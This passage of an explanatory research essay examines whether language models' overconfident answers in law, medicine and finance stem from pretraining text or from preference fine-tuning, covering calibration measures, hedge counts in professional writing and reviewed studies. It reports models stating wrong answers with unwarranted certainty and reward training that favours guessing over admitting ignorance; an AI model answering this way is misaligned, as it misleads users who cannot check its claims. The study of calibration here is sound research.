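# Where overconfident professional answers come from: pretraining text or preference fine-tuning

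## What overconfidence is, and what each explanation predicts

A language model is overconfident when, over many questions, it is right less often than its probabilities, stated percentages or tone would lead a reader to expect. This is most dangerous in medicine, law and finance, where the person asking often cannot check the answer. Suppose a defendant in a US federal lawsuit asks a chatbot how long she has to respond, and it replies, "You have 30 days from the date of service to file your answer." The usual limit is 21 days. Some state courts allow 30, so a model could easily pick up that figure from legal text, but a defendant who relies on it may lose by default.

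The confidence in that reply could have come from either of two stages of training. The model learned its law from text such as court guides, textbooks and exam keys, which state deadlines without caveats. Its developers then trained it on sample conversations and on people's judgments of which of two replies was better, and people may have preferred replies without caveats. Developers would have to change the text if it caused the confidence, but if the later training did, they could change what they reward instead.

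### How a chat model is made

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, developers run the model over a huge body of text and adjust its parameters so that it gives more probability to whichever token actually comes next. The quantity they minimise is the cross-entropy loss,

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}),$$

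where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. A model does best on this measure by matching frequencies. If sentences of a certain kind continue with "21 days" in seven cases out of ten and "30 days" in the other three, the loss is lowest when the model gives them 70% and 30%. The product is a base model, which continues text and does little else on command. *Knowledge without behavior* is the phrase for this in *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning.

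Many developers then add mid-training, a late stage of pretraining that uses selected text. The term has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) applies it to any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically one that mixes general text with code, mathematics and instruction-formatted data. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) also includes question-answer pairs in the mix, some of which developers make by rephrasing ordinary documents. Frontier models now routinely include such a stage, according to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026). This makes it harder to trace a model's habits to their source, because a model released as "base" may already have trained on many questions followed directly by answers.

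Post-training covers every step that turns the base model into an assistant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as refining the base model for a specific application. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to reproduce those answers, using the same next-token loss as in pretraining. The model is still learning to imitate text, but the text is a much smaller and more carefully chosen set.

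Preference fine-tuning works differently, because it uses comparisons. Raters see two answers to one prompt and pick the better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model $r$ to these choices, commonly by assuming that a rater prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ with probability

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}},$$

and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the separate reward model and directly raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Neither method, in its ordinary form, contains a term that checks whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy. If raters dislike "I think", the scores will carry that dislike whether or not the doubt was justified.

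The last common stage is reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The model writes many attempts at a problem, for example in mathematics or programming, a program marks each attempt right or wrong, and training makes the successful ones more likely. *What Broke & Why* stresses that this training can only reinforce attempts the model already makes. If "I'm not sure" never appears among them, rewarding it has no effect. The same guide notes that developers often skip preference fine-tuning for reasoning and agent models, so a modern assistant's manner may not come from human ratings.

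The full training sequence is public for Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, 100 billion of mid-training, and another 50 or 100 billion of long documents, depending on the size of the model. They deliberately included instruction data and written-out reasoning in the mid-training mix, so the model they call Olmo 3 Base has already been trained on both. Post-training then consists of supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning on checkable answers. For the larger model, the base stages took about 47 days and post-training about nine. Ettinger and colleagues also released the data and intermediate models, so outsiders can measure confidence after each step, which they can't do with closed models.

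### Answering, probability and wording

The chatbot's reply about the court deadline may be overconfident in three ways, which may have different causes. The chatbot answered when it could have abstained, either by declining or by saying it did not know. It may have assigned "30 days" a higher probability than its record on such questions justifies. It also worded the answer without a hedge, a word or phrase such as "may" or "I think" that weakens commitment.

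The confidence a model expresses in words can differ from the probability it assigns to its answers. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers 50 trivia questions at 70% confidence and gets exactly 35 right. Its confidence matches its accuracy, yet it words every reply as "The answer is X." A model could also open every reply with "I'm not certain, but" while assigning 97% probability to each answer. Abstention is separate from both, since a model that declines to answer the hardest tenth of the questions may still be badly overconfident about the rest.

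Abstention is the simplest to measure. Researchers report the share of questions a model declines alongside its accuracy on those it attempts, because a model that declines everything makes no errors. The test must allow the model to decline. A multiple-choice exam that accepts only A, B, C or D gives every model an abstention rate of zero. Reports are more useful when they count each behaviour separately. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) describes one example, in which the *Columbia Journalism Review* gave chatbots snippets of news articles and asked for the headline, date and publisher. ChatGPT answered wrongly 67% of the time, hedged in 7.5% of its responses and never declined.

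For probability, the most direct measure is the token probability. On a multiple-choice question, researchers end the prompt at "Answer:" and read off how much probability the model gives to each letter. A free-text reply has many tokens, and multiplying their probabilities penalises length, so researchers often take the geometric mean over the $T$ tokens of reply $y$ to question $x$:

$$\bar{p} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right).$$

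*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this figure and counts any wrong answer at 0.95 or above as a high-confidence error. In long replies, the average can hide doubt about the one token that matters. Suppose the sentence about the deadline has 16 tokens, and the model gives 15 routine ones a probability of 99% each but "30" only 40%. Then $\bar{p}$ is still 0.94.

Sampling agreement avoids that problem by comparing replies by meaning. Researchers ask the model the same question repeatedly, with some randomness in its choice of words, and measure the share of replies that agree. If eight out of ten replies give 30 days, however phrased, the agreement is 80%. Huang and colleagues draw ten replies per question to see whether a confident error recurs each time or is a fluke of sampling. The method also works on commercial models whose makers do not disclose token probabilities,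 though it requires ten answers instead of one.

Stated confidence is what the model writes when someone asks how sure it is. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, ask for it both as a percentage and as one of seven labels from "very low" to "very high", which they convert to evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1. They also use a hybrid called P(True), in which they show the model a proposed answer, ask whether it is correct, and read the probability of the token "true". Stated figures are easy to collect, but they depend on how the request is phrased and reflect both the model's uncertainty and its habits in writing about percentages.

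Measuring confidence in wording requires counting hedges and boosters (words such as "certainly" that strengthen a claim). Ulmer and colleagues search texts for a fixed list of these markers and have to subtract false matches, such as "possible" inside "impossible". *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) puts plain statements in a third category. The reply about the 30 days is a plain statement that most readers would take as certain, but a study that counted only boosters would miss it because it contains none.

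A count of markers also leaves open whether they fall in the right places. For that Ulmer and colleagues use Yule's $Y$, a measure of association. Writing $b$ for answers with boosters and $h$ for answers with hedges, and marking right and wrong answers by the subscripts $r$ and $w$,

$$Y = \frac{\sqrt{b_r h_w} - \sqrt{b_w h_r}}{\sqrt{b_r h_w} + \sqrt{b_w h_r}}.$$

This measure equals 1 when boosters accompany only right answers and hedges only wrong ones, and −1 when the pattern is reversed. Converting hedges into percentages is much less reliable. In the studies Ulmer and colleagues review, people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%.

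These signals can give conflicting results for the same model, so in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) ask evaluators to always state which signal they are testing. Much of the apparent disagreement about where overconfidence comes from may be disagreement about which signal to look at.

### Calibration, with 100 bar-exam questions

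Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. A model is calibrated if, among the answers it gives at confidence $p$, a fraction $p$ are right:

$$\Pr(\text{right} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p.$$

Calibration describes a set of answers, so no single answer can be calibrated or miscalibrated. A weak model can be perfectly calibrated if its confidence is as low as its accuracy.

The crudest measure is the signed gap, mean confidence minus accuracy, which is positive when the model is overconfident. Errors in opposite directions cancel in it, however. Expected calibration error (ECE) prevents this by sorting the $N$ answers into $M$ bands of confidence, taking the gap in each band without its sign, and averaging:

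$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in band $m$, and acc and conf are the accuracy and mean confidence there. Zero is perfect. The Brier score needs no bands. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $\hat{p}_i$ in answer $i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better:

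$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2.$$

In another invented example, a base model and its chat version each answer the same 100 multiple-choice questions from a bar exam, and confidence is the token probability of the chosen letter. The base model averages 62% confidence and gets 60 right, while the chat model averages 92% and gets 66 right.

| Model | Confidence band | Questions | Mean confidence | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap (points) |
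|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | under 50% | 40 | 40% | 14 | 35% | +5 |
| Base | 50–75% | 20 | 60% | 13 | 65% | −5 |
| Base | over 75% | 40 | 85% | 33 | 82.5% | +2.5 |
| Chat | under 50% | 0 | – | – | – | – |
| Chat | 50–75% | 10 | 65% | 5 | 50% | +15 |
| Chat | over 75% | 90 | 95% | 61 | 67.8% | +27.2 |

The signed gaps are 62 − 60 = 2 points for the base model and 92 − 66 = 26 points for the chat model. For the base model, ECE is 0.40 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.05 + 0.40 × 0.025 = 0.04, twice the signed gap, because the model is underconfident in the middle band. For the chat model, ECE is 0.10 × 0.15 + 0.90 × 0.272 = 0.26. After chat training, the model answered six more legal questions correctly, while its confidence rose by 30 points.

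If every answer carries the mean confidence of its band, the Brier scores are 0.196 for the base model and 0.291 for the chat model. Assigning 66% confidence to every one of the chat model's answers would improve its score to 0.224 and bring its ECE to exactly zero, but would not show a user which answers to doubt. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give this as a reason not to rely on ECE alone, and they point out that ECE depends on the choice of bands. With a single band, the base model's ECE would be 0.02.

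Another measure, AUROC, shows how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half, so guessing scores 0.5. In this example, AUROC falls from 0.74 to 0.54 after chat training, and lowering all of the chat model's confidences uniformly could not reverse that drop. If chat training had instead added the same amount to every confidence, AUROC would not have changed, and subtracting that amount would have undone the change.

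Published ECE figures also differ in what they count. The bar-exam example scores only the letter the model chose, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues score the probability of all four options on each question. When those four probabilities add up to 100%, mean confidence and mean accuracy are both 25%. The signed gap is then zero for every model, and miscalibration can be seen only within individual confidence bands. ECEs from the two methods should not be compared directly.

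### Three accounts of where it comes from

One explanation is that models inherit the tone of their source text. Statute summaries and answer keys don't hedge, so a model that has learned to continue such text will give flat answers to whatever looks like a professional question. Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, argue for a version of this using a small model that they trained only on Classical Chinese, with no post-training. In their view, a model's expressions of doubt follow the conventions of the text and are unrelated to the model's own uncertainty. For example, ministers in the classical histories write "this foolish minister does not know" as a courtesy and then answer in detail, so a model can learn the phrase as etiquette. Chen and colleagues conclude that "I don't know", as a signal of real ignorance, does not emerge from text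 prediction and needs explicit training. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) suggests something similar about stated percentages, that models may be imitating people, who tend to use round and mostly high numbers when they talk about confidence.

The inherited account most naturally explains confident wording and the habit of answering, and it explains inflated probabilities less easily. If ten guides all answer a question without hedging, but seven give 21 days and three give 30, a base model that had learned them well would also answer without hedging, yet it would assign 21 days a probability of only 70%. Explaining inflated probabilities by pretraining requires a further assumption, for example that the text repeats one answer far more often than it is true.

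The more widely held explanation is that post-training causes overconfidence. Huang and colleagues call it "a primary driver" of confident errors. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense say the reason is institutional, since developers optimise what they measure and seldom measure calibration. DeVilling makes the strongest claim, that confident fabrication is a structural consequence of RLHF, because raters prefer polished, complete answers and mark down admissions of ignorance. His argument is philosophical and relies on other people's measurements.

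Under this heading there are really several hypotheses, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. *Relying on the Unreliable* traces the taste for boosters to RLHF in particular, which is a claim about wording. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) draws the line by training objective: imitation of examples, as in supervised fine-tuning, tends to produce calibrated confidence, and optimising a reward tends to inflate it. That would clear one part of post-training and convict the rest. *BaseCal* (2026) collects four mechanisms from earlier work:

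- Reward bias: reward models score confident answers higher whether or not they are right.
- Preference collapse: training concentrates probability on the favoured answer and starves the alternatives.
- Data overlap: fine-tuning covers material that was already in the pretraining text, and so can add confidence without adding knowledge.
- Catastrophic forgetting: later training overwrites something the base model had learned.

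Only reward bias and preference collapse depend on preference training. Overlap and forgetting could do their damage during supervised fine-tuning.

On the mixed account, pretraining creates the guessing and later stages keep or amplify it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove that text prediction puts statistical pressure on a model to produce errors even when the text contains none. They argue that post-training removes many of these errors, but that developers choose models by accuracy scores, which reward guessing. Suppose a right answer scores one point and a wrong answer or a blank scores zero. A guess with probability $p$ of being right then scores $p$ on average, so any guess that might be right beats a blank. If a wrong answer instead lost $L$ points, guessing would raise the expected score only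 when $p > L/(1+L)$, which for a three-point penalty means being more than 75% sure.

Others who hold a mixed view weight the stages differently. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the same research, co-author Vempala puts more of the blame on post-training, which he says destroys the calibration that pretraining supplied. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) raises the possibility that post-training strengthens an existing tendency toward confident behaviour. Ulmer and colleagues think the pretraining text, the instruction data and the human preferences each add a skew in turn.

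A mixed account can fit almost any finding unless its proponents make it specific. If later training only preserves the overconfidence from pretraining, a chat model should be about as overconfident as its base model, but if later training amplifies it, the chat model should be more overconfident. In the version worth testing, the habit of answering comes from pretraining and most of the excess probability comes from later training.

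### What each account predicts

The predictions below are based on a version of each explanation that is specific enough to be proven wrong. "Specialist models" are models that developers have further pretrained on text from a single field, such as medical papers. "Altered training" means changing one training stage while keeping the others the same.

| Evidence | Inherited tone and exam format | Post-training | Mixed |
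|---|---|---|---|
| Source texts | Professional text rarely hedges or admits ignorance; models hedge more in fields whose texts hedge more | Hedging in the source text matters little; the bias sits in preference data and reward models | Source text seldom models abstention; later scoring gives abstention no credit |
| Base models | Answer almost everything, without hedges, and with confidence already well above accuracy | Token probabilities close to accuracy; no marked preference for boosters | Answer almost everything, but with token probabilities close to accuracy |
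| Chat models | About as overconfident as their base models | Much wider gap than in the base model; fewer hedges | Guessing persists, and the gap widens |
| Specialist models | Confidence and wording shift toward the field's style before any chat training | Little shift from field text alone; the gap follows the post-training recipe | Field text changes which questions the model can answer; post-training sets most of the gap |
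| Altered training | Adding hedged or abstaining text to pretraining changes the finished chat model; new rewards do little | New rewards or preference pairs shrink the gap with the same pretraining | Rewarding abstention reduces guessing; changing the text alone leaves much of it |

Some rows of the table distinguish the accounts better than others. Accurate probabilities in a base model would be strong evidence against the inherited account of probability, but not against its account of wording. An audit of source texts could rule out the inherited account of wording if professional writing hedges generously. It could not establish that account, because a model might ignore the tone of its sources or lose it in later training. The chat-model row cannot separate the post-training account from the mixed one when token probability is the only measure, since both predict that the gap will widen.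 The two accounts make different predictions about abstention, but a bar exam with four answer choices and no option to abstain cannot test them.

Models whose developers skipped preference fine-tuning provide a further test. They should be less overconfident than models trained on human ratings if those ratings cause the overconfidence, but no less overconfident if any kind of reward optimisation is enough to cause it.

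## Checking how much professional texts hedge

If models learn to give unhedged answers from their pretraining text, that text should contain many of them. Anyone can check this by counting hedges and boosters, without running a model. Linguists were counting them in academic writing well before chatbots existed. But they mostly studied journals and court judgments, which a worried patient or defendant is unlikely to read.

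### Running the count

An auditor first has to choose which texts to check. "Medical text" is too broad a category because it includes journal articles, textbooks, radiology reports and medication leaflets, whose writers may hedge at very different rates. The auditor needs to count hedges in each kind of text separately and, ideally, weight each count by that kind's share of the training data. Outsiders don't know these shares for most commercial models, but they could work them out for Olmo 3, whose developers released its training data.

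The auditor should next choose a list of hedges and boosters, and fix it before counting so as not to tune it to the result. Dividing the matches by the number of words gives a rate, usually per thousand or per million words. The rate depends heavily on the length of the list, so comparisons are safe only between texts counted with the same list. The linguist Hyland, in *Disciplines and Discourses*, searched research articles for 320 expressions that signal a writer's attitude or address the reader, and found 14,500 hedges per million words. Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, searched forum answers for five hedging phrases and found 436 per million. This thirty-fold difference can't show whether forum users hedge less than academics, because one list was so much longer than the other.

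Lists also differ on which words are hedges and which are boosters. Zhou and colleagues count "it should be" as a hedge, while Ulmer and colleagues class "should" as a booster, along with "likely", "probable" and "I believe". Ulmer and colleagues built their list for general text, and it would make serious errors on legal texts. It counts "must", "shall", "evidence", "proof" and "conviction" as boosters, but in "The defendant must serve an answer within 21 days", "must" states a duty, and in a criminal judgment "conviction" means a finding of guilt. The list would cause the opposite error with "may", which it counts as a hedge, because "The court may extend the deadline" grants a power and expresses no doubt.

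The auditor has to read samples in context, because even "100%", which looks like the strongest booster, can express doubt, as in "I'm not 100% sure". Zhou and colleagues set aside its uses in computer code, then read 50 instances from forum questions and 50 from answers. Writers negated it in 44 of the 100, often to express doubt, and expressed complete certainty in only three.

The most careful work of this kind is *The BioScope corpus* (Vincze, Szarvas and colleagues, 2008), which describes a collection of more than 20,000 hand-marked sentences from biology papers, abstracts and radiology reports. Two linguists independently marked every hedge and negation, along with the part of the sentence it applies to, and a third settled their disagreements. Vincze and colleagues found that the same word can be a hedge in one sentence and a plain report in another. "Appears" is a hedge in "appears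 to be successful", but in a sentence about larvae that "usually appear" two days after their siblings, the word just means that they emerge. Phrases can also express doubt without using a typical hedge word. A radiologist who writes that a finding "cannot be completely excluded" is hedging, though the phrase looks like a negation, and "raises the question of" is a hedge although none of its words would be on a list of hedge words.

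### Medicine: journals, textbooks and leaflets

Hedges are common in research articles. Hyland searched 30 articles from leading journals in each of eight disciplines, 1.4 million words in total, for hedges and boosters, and checked every match in context. Hedges outnumbered boosters by two and a half to one. Marketing had the most hedges, at 20,000 per million words, and mechanical engineering the fewest, at 8,200. Hyland's explanation is that scientists and engineers can rely on methods their readers already accept, while writers in softer fields have to argue for their interpretations and leave room for other readings.

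Medicine was not among the eight. The nearest was biology, with 13,600 hedges and 3,900 boosters per million words. Vincze and colleagues found a similar pattern in BioScope using a different measure, with a hedge in 17.7% of the sentences in abstracts and 19.4% of those in full papers. The figure for full papers is less reliable than it looks because it is based on nine articles, five from a fruit-fly database and four from a bioinformatics journal, according to *The BioScope corpus*, a University of Szeged page that distributes the data.

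In *An investigation of the use of boosters and hedges*, Shafaei and Hosseini (2026) found no significant difference between how often hedges and boosters appeared in the introductions of medical research articles. They looked only at introductions, which largely recount what other people have established and why it matters, so their result may understate how much medical researchers hedge about their own findings.

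Textbooks differ from journal articles, and they matter more here because students' questions to chatbots are closer to what textbooks cover. Hyland's *Metadiscourse* (2005) reports a comparison of chapters from 21 introductory textbooks with research articles from the same three disciplines, and a larger count covering 56 chapters from eight disciplines. The table adds the journal counts from *Disciplines and Discourses*.

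| Texts | Hedges per million words | Boosters per million words | Hedges per booster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research articles, three disciplines | 16,700 | 4,200 | 4.0 |
| Textbook chapters, same three disciplines | 6,400 | 3,500 | 1.8 |
| Research articles, eight disciplines | 14,500 | 5,800 | 2.5 |
| Research articles, biology only | 13,600 | 3,900 | 3.5 |
| Textbook chapters, eight disciplines | 8,100 | 5,300 | 1.5 |

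In the three-discipline comparison, textbooks had 62% fewer hedges than articles and 17% fewer boosters. Textbook authors seem to remove the hedges and leave plain statements. A biologist writing for other biologists says it "seems likely that these genes may contribute" to a mechanism, while a textbook author explains without hedging how a cell makes an enzyme from the information in DNA. Hyland attributes the difference to audience, because researchers have to persuade experts who may object, while textbook authors set out what those experts have already accepted. If models learned their manner from textbooks, they should favour plain statements over "certainly" and "undoubtedly".

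Textbooks still contain more hedges than boosters. Their writers hedge about the distant past, the future and generalisations that a colleague might dispute. Hyland quotes a mycology passage that describes an abandoned theory with "it was argued" and "would", and the current one with "We now know". A model that had learned this pattern well would hedge on open questions and state settled answers plainly.

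Writers for the general public remove still more hedges. *Metadiscourse* retells an example from the rhetoric scholar Jeanne Fahnestock about a 1980 research article on sex differences in mathematics scores. The researchers wrote that they "favour the hypothesis" of a difference in ability, called this "probably" the result of several causes, and admitted that their data fitted numerous other hypotheses. *Newsweek* reported the difference in ability as their conclusion, without a hedge. If the same thing happens when clinical trial results are turned into a patient leaflet, the leaflet will hedge much less than the research behind it.

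Neither Hyland's collections nor BioScope includes patient leaflets or clinical guidelines, so they can't show whether it does. Guidelines would also need a different method, because many grade their evidence with labels such as "low certainty" and their recommendations as "strong" or "conditional", and an ordinary list of hedges contains none of these. Searching for listed hedges would also miss uncertainty expressed in numbers, as in "3 in 100 patients have this reaction". Ulmer and colleagues, reviewing studies of how people communicate risk, report that speakers in medicine tend to prefer numerical expressions, and more so when the consequences are serious.

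### Law: mostly judgments

Legal linguists have concentrated on courts. *Dissenting with Conviction and Deference* (Daniel, 2025) found more boosters than hedges in 62 dissenting opinions from Nigeria's Supreme Court, the reverse of Hyland's result for academic articles. But by Daniel's analysis, most of the boosters marked solidarity rather than certainty, so their number supports the inherited account less than it appears to.

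Hedging rates from one kind of legal document do not carry over to another, either. Vass, in *Lexical verb hedging in legal discourse*, compared hedging verbs in American law journal articles, Supreme Court majority opinions and Supreme Court dissents, and found a different pattern in each. Giampieri, in *Politeness in Supreme Court decisions and opinions*, examines hedges and boosters as signs of politeness in texts from the British and American supreme courts and the European Court of Justice. *A positive theory and empirical analysis of strategic word choice* examines whether district court judges hedge strategically to protect their preferred outcomes within a hierarchy of courts.

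Court judgments are also an odd source to learn tone from. When a judge writes "The appeal is dismissed", that sentence dismisses the appeal, so a hedge would make no sense. A chatbot that wrote the same way would lack the authority that makes the tone appropriate.

None of these four studies covers briefs, advice memos or consumer legal pages, which are the legal writing closest to a chatbot's job. Lawyers presumably hedge more in a memo than in a brief, since a memo warns a client about risks and a brief argues the client's case, but counts from judgments can't test this. Those counts also don't help with the defendant who wanted to know her deadline. The most relevant sources for her question are court guides and law firms' websites, which may well hedge less than any other legal texts.

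### Finance: two halves of an annual report

Company reports are useful for comparison because each contains two very different kinds of prose. Hyland studied 137 letters to shareholders, mostly from the early 1990s, by the chief executives of companies listed in Hong Kong. He compared them with the directors' reports, which companies must include by law. He counted every expression that guides the reader or shows the writer's attitude, a much wider class than hedges and boosters. The letters had 20,800 of these per million words, and the directors' reports had 9,100.

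Hedges made up nearly a quarter of the total in the letters, or about 5,000 per million words, and outnumbered boosters. For the directors' reports, Hyland gives only a combined figure of 1,300 per million words for hedges, boosters, expressions of attitude, remarks to the reader and uses of "I" or "we", so hedges alone can't exceed that. Of all the texts counted, these reports come closest to the toneless professional text described in the inherited account. They list acquisitions, assets and directors, which leaves little to be unsure about.

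The hedges in the letters don't track uncertainty very closely. Executives used boosters to project confidence in the company, and hedges to soften disappointing results and protect themselves in case a forecast failed. Some hedges were only polite. One chairman wrote that two events of the year "might be regarded as milestones" in the group's history, although he presumably had no doubt that they were.

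Researchers who study company filings often use a different tool, the Loughran-McDonald uncertainty word list. It contains hedges such as "may" and "might", but also words such as "fluctuate" and "contingency", which describe uncertain conditions. "Exchange rates fluctuate", for example, is an unhedged statement about an uncertain condition. A company can therefore score high either by hedging often or by describing its risks without hedging, and an audit of tone would have to separate the two.

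The letters and directors' reports also don't include the financial writing most like personal advice, such as analysts' reports to investors and web pages on whether to pay off a mortgage early. These have different readers and legal risks from a chairman's letter, so the rate of hedging in a chairman's letter is a poor guide to the rate in these texts.

### Forum answers hedge more than forum questions

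Many people think models learn their confident tone from forums, where strangers answer each other's questions with great assurance. Zhou and colleagues checked this in the Pile, a large public collection of pretraining text. They counted seven boosters and five hedges in the part from Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer sites on programming and many other subjects. The rates below are per million words, and those for the "other" phrases are calculated by subtraction from the paper's totals.

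| Phrases | Questions | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| All boosters | 279.6 | 103.7 |
| "I know" | 245.2 | 69.0 |
| Other boosters | 34.4 | 34.7 |
| All hedges | 222.3 | 436.2 |
| "I think" | 162.2 | 302.7 |
| Other hedges | 60.1 | 133.5 |

On Stack Exchange, people who answered used about twice as many hedges as people who asked, and well under half as many boosters. A model that had only picked up the habits of these answers would therefore sound more tentative than the person asking, which counts against the view that models learn overconfidence from forums.

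The difference in hedges is more robust than the difference in boosters. Without "I know", the booster rates are practically identical, and that phrase isn't always a booster. Someone who writes "I know I could use a loop, but" is telling readers what they don't need to explain, and a plain text search would also match "How do I know if it worked?", which is the opposite of a booster. Without "I think", answers still contain more than twice as many hedges.

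Here too, some of the phrases serve a social purpose. Zhou and colleagues read 100 samples of two of them. In questions, people used "I'm sure" 34 times to admit ignorance or show that they belonged to the group, as in "I'm sure it's a simple error", and 22 times to narrow down a problem. In answers, people used "I think" 25 times to give an instruction or correction politely. Someone who writes "I think this should work for you" may be certain that it will.

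Questions are longer than answers, so the gap in hedges narrows when counted per post, to about 64 per thousand answers against 51 per thousand questions. At that rate, at least 93% of answers contain none of the five hedges. Some of those answers will have hedges that weren't on the list, but a great many must consist of plain statements. The Stack Exchange count is therefore evidence against the idea that forum answers are full of boosters, but models could still have learned plain assertion from them.

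### From what is in the text to what a model copies

An audit can show what text was available for a model to imitate, but establishing that the model imitated it also requires measuring the model. Two of these studies attempt such a measurement.

Ulmer and colleagues compared the frequency of markers (hedges and boosters together) in text and in model replies. Their texts were 10,000 news articles, 1,000 scientific preprints, 50,000 Reddit comments and 500 old books from Project Gutenberg, and the mix of markers differed between them. They then put exam questions from many subjects to six commercial chat models of 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and ranked the markers by how often each appeared in the replies. To compare two rankings they used Kendall's tau,

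$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D},$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs of markers that both rankings put in the same order and $D$ the number they put in opposite orders, ignoring ties. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. They found values from 0.33 to 0.53, so if one picks two markers at random, the text and the replies agree about which is commoner between 67% and 77% of the time.

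We would expect this result if models copied their markers from text, but it is weak evidence that they did. Ulmer and colleagues say they could not confirm whether the models had trained on these texts. A larger problem is that "might" is more common than "incontrovertibly" in almost any English, so two unrelated collections would also produce a positive tau. A better test would compare this tau with the one between two of the collections, such as the news articles and the Reddit comments. It would be stronger evidence still if replies to medical questions matched medical text better than news, but none of the four collections is specifically medical, legal or financial. All six models had also been through post-training, which may or may not have changed their choice of markers.

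The same comparison for percentages gave weaker correlations, from 0.06 to 0.47. Zhou and colleagues found that the frequency of percentages in the Pile peaks sharply at 50%, 95% and 100%. Ulmer and colleagues found "100" especially often in news articles, where people quoted often express complete certainty. These peaks fit the earlier suggestion that models imitate people when they state their confidence as a percentage.

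The other attempt comes closer to testing cause and effect. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-3, a base model, trivia questions followed by the opening of an answer, such as "I'm certain it's" or "I would need to double check but maybe it's", and let the model continue. Across four sets of questions, accuracy averaged 40% after confident openings and 47% after hedged ones. If GPT-3 had learned to associate certainty with being right, the confident openings should have produced better answers. On one set, it got 42% right after "I'm certain it's" and 56% after "I would need to double check but maybe it's". It also spread its probability slightly more evenly over the runner-up answers after a hedge. GPT-4 showed a smaller difference in the same direction, with 79% accuracy after confident openings and 82% after hedged ones.

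Zhou and colleagues suggest that the models are mimicking text in which people write "I'm sure" when asking and "I think" when answering. If they are right, this is evidence that the models imitate their training text, even when the pattern has little to do with certainty. But they also found that much of the drop in accuracy came from openings with verbs that presume the answer is true, such as "We realize it's", and these are rare in trivia answers of any kind. They ruled out the explanation that the model does badly after any unfamiliar phrase by showing that the predictability of an opening was unrelated to accuracy. Confirming the link would require changing the Stack Exchange text and retraining the model, which nobody did.

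In a smaller test in the same paper, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-3 choose the markers itself. They showed it about 50 worked examples with a hedge after each answer it had given a low probability, then asked it 100 new questions. It was right 74% of the time when it added a hedge and 83% when it didn't, so with a little prompting, a base model could use hedges somewhat as intended. It failed to do the same with boosters. When the examples instead had boosters after high-probability answers, it was right about 79% of the time with or without one.

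Politeness makes it harder to infer confidence from tone, in both text and models. According to research that Ulmer and colleagues review, people hedge more when they speak to someone of higher status and when a mistake would have serious consequences. Listeners think a doctor's "possible" means something more likely when it refers to deafness than to insomnia, even when the two are equally common, perhaps because they assume the doctor is softening bad news. Chat models follow some of these conventions too. When Ulmer and colleagues told six models to play a citizen at an audience with a monarch, the models almost always added some expression of confidence or doubt to their trivia answers. They did so much less consistently when they answered the same questions in a neutral setting.

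Unhedged sentences are just as hard to interpret. A textbook author who writes "Amoxicillin is a penicillin" doesn't need a hedge, because the fact is settled. To learn whether a field is overconfident in print, an auditor would have to sort claims by how well established they were when written, then compare how often the settled and disputed ones are hedged. None of the counts above does this, so a low rate of hedging may mean that the authors ignored uncertainty or that most of their claims were well established.

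Whether professional texts are themselves overconfident may hardly matter for models. A textbook author can write without hedging because she knows the subject and an editor has checked the page. A model can learn her tone from a few thousand pages without learning the particular fact a user asks about. It would then answer in the same tone, and its wording would be overconfident even though every sentence it learned from was justified. Pretraining text could therefore produce overconfident answers if a model learns a field's tone more thoroughly than its facts, and counting hedges in the text cannot detect that.

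## Why training on text alone favours answering over abstaining

A model that has learned to write like a textbook, but hasn't learned the fact a user wants, could still say that it doesn't know. Training on text does little to encourage this, because the questions in that text nearly always come with answers. Kalai and colleagues have also proved that a model which predicts text well will get some facts wrong even if every sentence it learned from was true. Together, these points are the strongest case for blaming pretraining.

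### Questions that come with answers

Exam banks have answer keys, and textbook exercises have solutions at the back. Companies write FAQ pages to answer questions, so they leave out the ones they can't answer. On a forum, someone who doesn't know the answer usually moves on without posting. A base model learns to match the frequencies in its training text, so if one question in a thousand gets the reply "I don't know", the model will give that reply about one time in a thousand, however often it lacks the answer.

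The exceptions are situations where people have to respond. A witness in court can't just skip a question, so hearing transcripts presumably contain many replies like "I don't recall".

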